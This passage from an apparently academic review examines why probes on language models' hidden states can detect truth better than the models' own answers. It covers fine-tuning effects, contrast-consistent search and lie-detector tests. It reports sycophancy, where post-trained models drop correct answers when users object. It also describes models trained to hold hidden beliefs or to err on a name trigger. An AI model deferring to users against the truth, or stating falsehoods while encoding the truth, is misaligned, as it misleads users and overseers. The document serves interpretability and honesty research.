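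Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give answers without support from its stored knowledge. They point out that the effect carried over to question types absent from training, where the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. But they tested only one model and did not probe its hidden states to check whether the lost answers were still there.

A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), favours a different explanation. The researchers first reproduced the loss in models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. They then taught it invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena",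 and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds of name should do similar harm, because it lacked the facts in either case.

They did not. With a million invented facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and random identifiers by no more than 4. A smaller test with 10,000 facts included two intermediate kinds of name, and the loss rose steadily with how closely the model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities:

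| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced by random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by a random one | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Made only from pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has a vector **k**ₓ that represents it, and each answer y has an output direction **u**_y. Learning that a new subject j has answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

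η ⟨**u**_y, **u**_a − **ū**⟩ · ⟨**k**_j, **k**_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, **ū** is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. A random identifier has a less similar representation, so its effect on Milan is much smaller.

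These experiments give more support to the idea that training damages stored facts than to the idea that it teaches models a habit of guessing. They do not fully replace the earlier explanation, because the invented facts all concerned one type of question, while Gekhman and colleagues had found harm to other types as well. Both processes may occur.

If new facts overwrite old ones, the correct answer disappears from both the hidden states and the output, so there is no gap. If they damage only the route by which a stored fact reaches the output, a probe may still recover the fact. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this second process causes some of the errors, but they did not test it. Their results show that fine-tuning can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, which is necessary but not sufficient for this explanation of the gap.

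### Confidence and withheld answers

Post-training can also change how sure a model appears. People may prefer answers that sound certain, and a reward for correct answers may favour putting nearly all the probability on one option. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found that the margins between true and false answers varied 3.9 times as widely in instruction-tuned models as in base models, a sign of more extreme probabilities.

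Training can make a model's probabilities more extreme without changing any of its answers. Suppose a base model gives the true answer 60% and the false one 40%. If training doubles the log-odds, the true answer receives 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%. The model's calibration may be worse, but its top answer and accuracy stay the same. Distorted confidence widens the probe-generation gap only if it moves some answers across the decision threshold, for example by making the model favour "Yes" regardless of the question. Adjusting the threshold should remove much of that effect.

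Refusals pose a different problem, because a model that declines to answer states nothing false but may still hold the correct answer. In a variant of their experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all the questions. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained to say "I don't know" was thus more reliable when it answered, but it withheld some answers that the same base model could give when fine-tuned on the original answers.

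Whether a trained refusal counts as a gap depends on the scoring. If researchers mark refusals as errors, a model trained to refuse will have lower stated-answer accuracy than a probe might achieve. If they compare only the probabilities of "True" and "False", the measurement leaves refusals out. A base model has not been trained to refuse, but it may still write "I don't know" where a human author probably would, or drift into another question. Its free answers could therefore also show an apparent gap, but for a different reason.

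### The strong claim and the weak claim

The post-training view combines two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim is that a gap arises only through post-training. A single sound example of a gap in a base model is enough to refute it, however large the effects of post-training are in other models. Experiments like that of Liang and colleagues cannot counter such an example, because they show that RLHF can cause false answers, not that nothing else can.

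For an example to be sound, the model must have had no post-training, including any fine-tuning by the researchers to make it answer questions. The probe must also do better than a classifier that sees only the wording, and the researchers must have given the model a fair chance to answer. GPT-J's gap on CREAK clearly meets the first condition but is weaker on the last, because a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Defenders of the strong claim could also object that newer base models have seen assistant-like text. This helps them little, because such text may teach a model to imitate an assistant, but the model still gets no reward for approval.

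The weak claim is that post-training widens, narrows or otherwise changes the gap. A base-model example leaves this claim untouched, since it shows only that the gap was above zero at the start. Testing the claim requires measuring the same model before and after post-training, on the same questions and with comparable prompts. The change in the gap is then

(change in probe accuracy) − (change in stated-answer accuracy).

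Both parts need reporting, as an invented example shows:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Stated-answer accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| After training for approval | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After training on correct answers | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| After a mixture of both | 86% | 74% | 12 points |

In the last row, post-training improved both accuracies but did not change the gap, so someone who saw only the gap might conclude that post-training had no effect.

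None of the experiments on approval and new facts makes this comparison in full. Wen and colleagues took their first measurements after supervised fine-tuning and had no working probe for truth. Gekhman and colleagues began with a true base model but measured only its answers. Their findings make the weak claim plausible, especially for stated answers, but don't show how the probe-generation gap changes.

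Two gaps of the same size may have different causes. A base model might repeat a false claim in the prompt because documents that contain a claim are likely to repeat it, while an assistant might do so because agreement earned more reward. Post-training could remove some errors of the first kind and add as many of the second, so a gap of unchanged size would not show that the original cause remained. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, but that dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent before post-training. Post-training cannot have caused a gap in a base model, but a similar gap in its chat version still needs its own explanation.

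## The view that the gap comes from how it is measured

The gap may come from the way researchers compare probes with answers, rather than from the model itself. They fit a probe to the task, then compare its results with answers the model gave without any such fitting. If this produces the gap, neither pretraining nor post-training can explain it. The problem affects both base and chat models, but it is worse for base models because it is harder to get them to answer questions.

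### Unequal help

A supervised probe typically learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled statements. The labels define the task and set the cut-off between true and false. A base model gets a prompt, which it may not treat as a question.

When researchers compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, the model's answer is also a kind of linear classifier. The difference log p(YES) − log p(NO), called the margin, equals

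m = **u** · **h**,

where **h** is the final hidden state after normalization and **u** is the difference between the output directions of the two words. The model answers YES when m is above zero. A probe on the same layer computes **w** · **h** + b, but logistic regression chooses **w** and b to fit the labels, while pretraining sets **u** to predict text. With enough training data, the probe should therefore do about as well as the output or better, even if the model hides nothing. Some gap in the probe's favour is to be expected.

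Villuri and colleagues measured how much of a gap comes from the cut-off alone. Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions and so scored 50%, while a probe scored 89.8%. But the model's margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off by an amount fitted on other logical structures raised the model's accuracy to 81.0%, closing 31 points of the roughly 40-point gap. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.9%, mostly by centring the margins on the cut-off.

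For GPT-J, by contrast, the threshold adjustment by Burns and colleagues closed only a small part of the gap. The model may have failed to recognise the task, and no cut-off can repair that. Different kinds of help remove different problems:

| Help for the output | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Uncertainty about the task and the expected answer words, and often a bias towards one label | The probe's much larger supply of labels |
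| An adjusted cut-off | A bias towards one label | Errors in how the model ranks true and false statements |
| Training the output on the probe's labels | The probe's advantage in labels | Doubt about whether the training changed what it was meant to measure |

Fine-tuning the whole network on the probe's labels would be the most thorough help, but the result would no longer be a base model. Researchers could freeze the weights and train only a prompt, made of vectors placed before each question. If that closed the gap, the labels would be enough to explain it. They could also train only **u**, but this amounts to fitting a probe on the last layer, so asking the model and probing it are not sharply distinct.

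The best reply is that some gaps remain when the comparison doesn't depend on a cut-off. Gekhman and colleagues rank answers in pairs, so a general bias towards "True" cancels out. They scored the output in three ways: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model gives to a proposed answer being true. The probe beat all three in each model, with a relative advantage ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. But unlike the output scores, the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, which could explain part of its advantage. The models were also instruction-tuned.

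A model that needs four examples to answer correctly still answers wrongly without them, so the original error is real. But the fact that help corrects the error changes what the gap means. If moving a cut-off corrects the answers, the information had already reached the output, and there is no need to suppose that the model conceals it.

Comparing the probe with the margin separates these cases. Villuri and colleagues did this for their logic questions and for a second task, in which the model had to work out where an ant ends up after a series of moves:

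| Task | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Ant, short paths | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Ant, long paths | 0.54 | 0.58 |

For the larger model on logic, the probe found almost nothing that the output lacked. On short paths the probe found somewhat more, and on long paths neither the probe nor the output revealed much, presumably because the model had not worked out the answer.

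### What the probe has learned

Even with equal help, a probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, or because it tracks something that only correlates with truth. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for the first problem. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo had not been trained on these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task "selectivity".

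| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have done nearly as well on random labels. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

Truth probes need a slightly different control. If every statement had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, and the test would be too easy to pass. The random labels must instead be assigned to something that recurs, such as the country a statement mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states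 in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper checks for this with one control that gives each position a random label and another that shuffles the real labels within each position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.5% on the control task, although other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. Low selectivity therefore suggests that a probe may have failed but doesn't prove it.

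High selectivity is also weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because the probe may be detecting some other real feature of the hidden states. When a probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be correct, that feature could easily be the difficulty of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved such predictions by at most about 3 points, a difference within the noise, over the best baseline built from the text and a rough category of difficulty. Villuri and colleagues found that, for freely written answers, ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data.

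Researchers usually detect such correlates with a transfer test, training the probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports such a test on LLaMA 30B, a base model from Meta. Neural-network probes were trained on several subjects and tested on one left out of training. They scored 81–83% on scientific facts but only 37–41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the negation would make this kind of mistake. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts to only 53–60%.

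Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more varied training data cannot fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and among those, the true statements are nearly the same as the ones that are "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that tracked any of these properties would do well on the test set. This is a particular problem for research on misconceptions, where common belief and truth differ.

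They also doubt that an accurate probe shows what the model believes. Someone could forecast share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, a probe could turn information in the hidden states into a judgment that the model never makes. They suggest that the pattern the probe reads counts as a belief only if the model also uses it when producing text.

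Later work partly answers the objection about negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes a proposal by Bürger and colleagues (2024) that models have two truth-related directions, one that tracks truth whether or not a statement is negated and one that reverses when it is. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may pick up the second. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

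A failure on negations may come from probing too early in the network. That doesn't explain the result on LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The cause may have been their nonlinear probes, their training data or the model itself.

Poulis and colleagues found other limits that choosing a better layer did not remove. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in lists of two reached an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so truth was decodable in the longer lists but along a different direction. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. In some layers, when the prompt asked whether a simple fact was correct, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A study that trains its probe on bare statements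 but scores the model's answers to questions may therefore be comparing different things.

Poulis and colleagues ran these experiments on four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families and did not analyse the models' answers. The results show how narrow a truth direction can be, but they do not measure a probe-generation gap or show how base models behave.

The most direct reply to the worry about correlates is a test that separates truth from the model's own answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". A probe trained only on Alice prompts could track either the truth or the model's answer, since the two match there. On Bob prompts, where the two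 can differ, these probes mostly still tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the Bob questions were also harder than the training questions. But because the researchers trained these models to give both sets of answers, the results show that a probe can pass this test, not that base models have such gaps.

Lie detectors have done worse in recent tests in messier settings. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) applied eight existing probes to 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and found that every detector based on hidden states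 or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

### Probes without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one and are not both near one half. It seems to avoid both problems because it needs no labels, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that these conditions do not single out knowledge.

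Take a yes-no question q. Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to q followed by "Yes", and p⁻ the probability it gives to q followed by "No". For each question, CCS penalises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss even if it detects only an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If h(q) is 1 when the question mentions an animal and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can output p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). These probabilities sum to one, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also zero.

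A second theorem extends this to probes with imperfect loss. For any probe, one can replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen set of questions. This reverses the probe's classification of those questions but only changes the sign of the quantity squared in the first term, so that term stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected second term that treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike, so it also stays the same. Therefore, for any probe that tracks truth and any other way of classifying the questions, there is a probe that classifies them that way with exactly the same loss.

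The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. CCS usually fits a linear probe, which may be unable to represent a given property. In practice, what the probe finds depends on which properties stand out in the hidden states, so Farquhar and colleagues deliberately introduced some. They used Chinchilla-70B, a pretrained model from DeepMind, along with T5-11B and its instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL. They don't say whether their T5-11B had only been pretrained, so the Chinchilla results are the clearest evidence about base models.

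In one experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of probes trained without labels fell to chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, whom "everyone" agreed with, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. They may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, which would give the same result.

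A less artificial version of the experiment used worked examples in which Alice misclassified any text about a company because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while two simpler methods that also use no labels stayed accurate. The researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, and they suspect that instruction tuning made this model more robust.

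Levinstein and Herrmann found that negation can act as a distractor for CCS probes without anyone planting it. On simple statements and their negations, probes for LLaMA 30B met the consistency conditions well but were only 50–57% accurate. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mainly learned to detect negation. The normalization that Burns and colleagues use to prevent this did not work. More elaborate consistency conditions would not be enough either, because the probabilities of "x is true and commonly believed" and of its negation also sum to one.

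In reply to this kind of worry, Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many such features, since predicting internet text requires a model to represent what different groups and individuals believe. The inferred-author account of pretraining supports their view, because if base models track the beliefs of many kinds of author, each set of beliefs could satisfy the consistency conditions.

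A stronger reply is that the theorem weakens claims based on CCS and similar unlabelled methods, but not gaps found with labelled probes. Farquhar and colleagues also trained probes with labels, and these worked well in all their experiments, so the truth was still decodable even though the unlabelled methods had no way to identify it. Results from Mallen and colleagues support this. On hard Bob questions, CCS recovered 54% of the difference in AUC when trained on easy Alice questions but only 15% when trained on all the examples.

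### Tests for a gap in a base model

Each argument implies checks that a gap should pass before it counts as evidence for or against an explanation. Few studies have run all of these checks, so they are best used to judge how strong a result is as evidence.

1. **Training history.** The model has had no post-training, including by the researchers.
2. **A fair prompt.** The gap remains after worked examples and a cut-off chosen on separate data. The probe also ranks true and false statements better than the output margin does.
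3. **Equal labels.** The gap remains when the output learns from the same labels as the probe, with the model's weights frozen.
4. **Comparison with the text.** The probe beats a classifier that sees only the wording and the difficulty of the question, and does much better on the real labels than on a suitable control task.
5. **Transfer.** A probe and layer chosen in advance still work on new subjects, negated statements and the prompt that the model actually answers. The test includes cases where truth differs from common belief and from the model's own answer.
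6. **Accuracy on errors.** The probe does clearly better than chance on the questions the model gets wrong.
7. **Planted distractors.** If the probe uses no labels, it ignores irrelevant words and opinions added to the prompt. The researchers report every random start, including the ones that failed.
8. **Effect on the answer.** Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction changes the answer as predicted. A gap can refute the claim that only post-training produces gaps without passing this test, but anyone who says that the model knows the truth and states something else needs it.

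## Misleading prefixes and contrast-consistent probes

If a model imitates false text while its hidden states still encode the truth, putting false answers in the prompt should make its own answers worse but leave a probe about as accurate as before. Burns and colleagues looked for this pattern with contrast-consistent search (CCS) and found it clearly in one of their six models, UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA had already been fine-tuned on question answering, so the result is weaker evidence about pretraining than it may seem.

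### How CCS works

The researcher turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts of which exactly one is true, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other tasks can use different endings, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Running the model on both texts gives two hidden states, **h**⁺ and **h**⁻.

These states differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. To remove the effect of the word, CCS subtracts from each state the average of all the states with the same ending:

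**z**⁺ = **h**⁺ − **μ**⁺ and **z**⁻ = **h**⁻ − **μ**⁻.

A linear probe then turns each result into a probability, p = σ(**θ** · **z** + b). Training chooses **θ** and b to minimise the same loss as before, averaged over all pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, and the second is the confidence loss. CCS needs both terms because a probe could reduce the first to zero by always outputting 0.5, or the second by assigning both texts a probability of zero.

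In an invented example, each hidden state has only two numbers. One depends mostly on the last word and the other on whether the text is true.

| Text | Hidden state | Average for that ending | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are cats mammals? Yes" | (5, 2.5) | (5, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| "Are cats mammals? No" | (−5, −0.2) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1.2) |

A probe that reads only the truth number gives p⁺ = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and p⁻ = σ(−1.2) ≈ 0.23. Other probes give different losses on the same pair:

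| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the truth number | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Reads the truth number in reverse | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Always answers one half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reads the word number, without subtraction | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

Without the subtraction, the best probe in the table would output "Yes" for every question. The subtraction sets the word number to zero for both texts, so that probe no longer works.

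To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, since both should equal the probability of "Yes". For the truth-reading probe, this gives (0.82 + 0.77) / 2 ≈ 0.79, so the answer is "Yes". The reversed probe gives 0.21, so its answer is "No", even though its loss is lower. CCS does not determine which end of the direction means "true".

Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each test set under both possible labelings and keeping the higher accuracy. Luck adds little to the score, because a probe that guessed on 400 questions would average about 52% this way. The rule matters more for a systematically wrong probe, since one that gets 30% of the questions right counts as 70% accurate. They did not apply this correction to the model's own answers. They also describe a way to choose the labeling without known answers, though they did not use it in their evaluation. If two statements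 fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group it falls into should be the false one.

Using labels to choose a probe's sign can also make a poor probe look good. Mallen and colleagues compared their probes with random directions, using labelled examples to set each direction's sign, and found that directions separating the answers reasonably well are fairly common.

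The confidence loss does more than rule out answers of one half. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b, a base model, with one or both of the losses. On statements about cities, both losses together gave 99% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 98% and the consistency loss alone 70%. Blocking the one-half solution by other means did not improve results with the consistency loss alone. They conclude that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. Truth is often, but not always, one of these directions in a contrast pair. Across nine datasets, accuracy ranged from 100% on simple comparisons of numbers to 54% on RTE, a set of questions about whether one text implies another.

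### The prefix experiment

Burns and colleagues put seven questions with false or nonsensical answers before each test question. The answers included 10 years for life expectancy in the United States, the moon for the site of the 1992 Olympics, and 42 for the square root of banana. They measured accuracy on ten datasets, averaging over about nine phrasings of each task. The output figures below are threshold-adjusted.

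| Model | Training beyond pretraining | Outputs | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | Question answering | 80.4% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 83.8% | 89.8% → 90.1% |
| T0 | Many tasks, including nine of the ten datasets | 90.5% → 88.2% | 77.6% → 75.0% | 90.5% → 90.3% |
| DeBERTa | Logical inference | 76.3% → 75.5% | 78.5% → 75.4% | 86.1% → 86.3% |
| RoBERTa | Logical inference | 64.3% → 65.6% | 62.1% → 62.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
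| T5 | Uncertain | 58.8% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 73.2% | 84.6% → 86.3% |
| GPT-J | None | 56.0% → 59.2% | 61.7% → 61.2% | 78.1% → 79.1% |

With the misleading prefix, CCS's accuracy lead over UnifiedQA's outputs grew from 1.7 points to 12.9. No other model showed a comparable increase, and in DeBERTa the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS more than that of the outputs.

The result for UnifiedQA also depends on which hidden states the probe uses. The model has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. For the figures in the table, Burns and colleagues gave the encoder both the question and a proposed answer and used the encoder's hidden states. When they used the decoder's states instead, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, only 2.6 points above the accuracy of the model's outputs. So with the prefix, right and wrong answers remained easy to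 distinguish in the encoder's states but became harder to distinguish in the decoder's, which are closer to the output. This is some evidence that CCS does not simply recover the model's answers.

It is less clear that the false answers in the prefix caused the drop. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledge that the prefix may lower accuracy because it is unlike the text the model was trained on. The size of the drop fits either explanation. UnifiedQA's fall from 80.4% to 70.9% could have come from reversing about 16% of its answers, as imitation of false text would suggest, or from answering about 31% of the questions at random because the unfamiliar prefix disrupted it.

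Burns and colleagues also looked at UnifiedQA's most probable tokens after a film review. Without the prefix, these were "positive" and "negative". With it, the two labels became less probable and many irrelevant tokens became more probable, including numbers, which also appear as answers in the prefix. They see this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. But a number is not a false answer to a question about a review's tone. The model may have copied the form of the earlier answers. If so, comparing the probabilities of two labels it no longer favoured would reveal little about whether it was imitating falsehoods.

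The stable probe accuracy shows that right and wrong answers remained distinguishable in the hidden states, which is all a gap requires, but it does not show that one fixed direction tracks the truth with and without the prefix. Burns and colleagues appear to have trained new probes on the prompts with the prefix. If the prefix had completely reversed how the hidden states encode right and wrong answers, a new supervised probe would have learned the reversed direction. A new CCS probe would also have scored just as well, because it is scored under whichever labeling gives the higher accuracy.

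### What the prefix did to base models

GPT-J is the only model in the table that is certainly a base model, and its outputs improved by 3.2 points with the prefix. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so this improvement is probably more than noise, but the half-point change in CCS may be noise. The gap between the supervised probe and the outputs narrowed from 22.1 points to 19.9. Perhaps the prefix, though nonsensical, made GPT-J more likely to follow a question with a short answer.

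This is the opposite of what the imitation argument predicts, but it is not strong evidence against the argument. GPT-J's accuracy was close to chance without the prefix, and a model that rarely recognises the task can hardly answer it wrongly on purpose or by imitation. The prefix also had little in common with the test questions, most of which asked for the tone or topic of a text, or whether one sentence followed from another. Showing the model worked examples of the same task with wrong labels is a more direct test.

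T5 fits the expected pattern slightly better, because the accuracy of its outputs fell by 2.8 points while that of CCS rose by 1.7. But the training data for the original T5 release appears to have included labelled tasks such as question answering. If Burns and colleagues used that version, their T5 was not a base model in the sense used here. The drop in output accuracy is also less than a third of the one in UnifiedQA.

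RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't provide evidence about base models here, since Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned both. The prefix experiment therefore provides no good example of a base model whose answers get worse while a probe stays accurate. It is also weak evidence that post-training produces the gap, because UnifiedQA and GPT-J differ in architecture and accuracy as well as training, and Burns and colleagues did not test the same model before and after fine-tuning.

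### Gaps without a prefix

The same paper's better evidence about base models comes from ordinary prompts. With these, a supervised probe beat GPT-J's outputs by 22.1 points, while CCS, which uses no labels, beat them by only 5.7. The other 16.4 points appear only when the probe is trained on correct answers, either because the labels help it find a direction that CCS misses or because they teach it the task.

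The supervised probe could have learned some of these tasks without using a truth-like feature. It receives both hidden states of a contrast pair together. To classify a film review, it only needs to detect whether the review is favourable, which the hidden states may encode regardless of which answer follows. CCS cannot easily do this. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so a probe that read only its tone would give them similar probabilities, and the consistency loss would penalise any that did not add up to one. The small CCS gap is therefore better evidence of a truth-like feature than the large supervised one, though CCS can still learn other features that satisfy its conditions.

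Transfer between tasks gives further support. CCS probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that detected only favourable reviews should not do that well on questions about news topics or everyday physics. However, most of the models included in these averages had gone through some fine-tuning.

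Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa without any fine-tuning. Its developers had trained it only to predict hidden tokens from the rest of a text. This is still training to predict text, so the model counts as a base model, although it does not write from left to right as GPT-J does.

The prompt stated that a review expressed a positive or negative sentiment and then gave the review. On 400 Amazon reviews, CCS identified the correct label 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the model's outputs. The probe used no labels, and neither the researchers nor the developers had fine-tuned the model, so the result avoids two of the main objections to other results. It shows that training on text alone can make a model's hidden states reflect whether a label fits a review.

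The 22-point gap is much less informative, because Burns and colleagues deliberately chose an output that should contain little information. They left no word hidden and compared the scores of "positive" and "negative" at the end of the review, where the model's most probable output is normally the word already there. Hiding the label in the prompt and letting the model fill it in would have been a fairer way to get an answer. The experiment shows that CCS can succeed where one particular output fails, but not that DeBERTa would have given the wrong label when prompted in a way that suited its training.

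### Later tests with other contexts

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, came closer to testing a capable base model with a misleading prompt. They gave Llama-2-7b school science questions, each with a few true facts that supported the right answer, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The prompt labeled these facts either all "correct" or all "incorrect" and then proposed an answer. Calling a true fact incorrect puts a relevant falsehood before the question, unlike a remark about the Olympics on the moon.

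They trained probes on prompts that affirmed the facts and applied the same probes to prompts that denied them. One was a supervised probe. Another, contrast-consistent reflection, is their own variant of CCS, which also needs no labels. The figures are the average probabilities given to the proposed answer being correct:

| Source of the probability | Right answer, facts affirmed | Right answer, facts denied | Wrong answer, facts denied | Wrong answer, facts affirmed |
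|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Variant of CCS | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Supervised probe | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

When the prompt denied the facts, the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers narrowed in the outputs and in both probes. It fell from 0.82 to 0.20 for the supervised probe and from 0.68 to 0.08 for the variant of CCS. The false context therefore substantially affected the hidden states at these layers, though on average both probes still favoured the right answer. Some of this change is reasonable, since a reader who trusts the prompt should also become less sure of an answer when the prompt denies the facts supporting it.

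Other changes in probability were not reasonable. For several probes trained without supporting facts in the prompt, random letters in place of the facts moved the probability about as much as the facts did. Training with the facts present roughly halved this effect. Even an irrelevant prefix can therefore disturb a probe, so a test of false prefixes needs irrelevant ones for comparison.

The same experiments show an ordinary gap between probe and output accuracy in a base model, Llama-2-7b. On the science questions, its outputs were 80% accurate and the best supervised probe was 96% accurate. The CCS variant reached 87% when trained with the facts in the prompt but only 63%, well below the outputs, when trained without them. Schouten and colleagues report each probe's accuracy at its best layer, which somewhat overstates how well the probes do. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned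 OLMo-7B and found that, in the later layers, the tuned model's hidden states depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a fact. Post-training may therefore make the internal representation of truth, and not only the answers, more sensitive to claims in the prompt.

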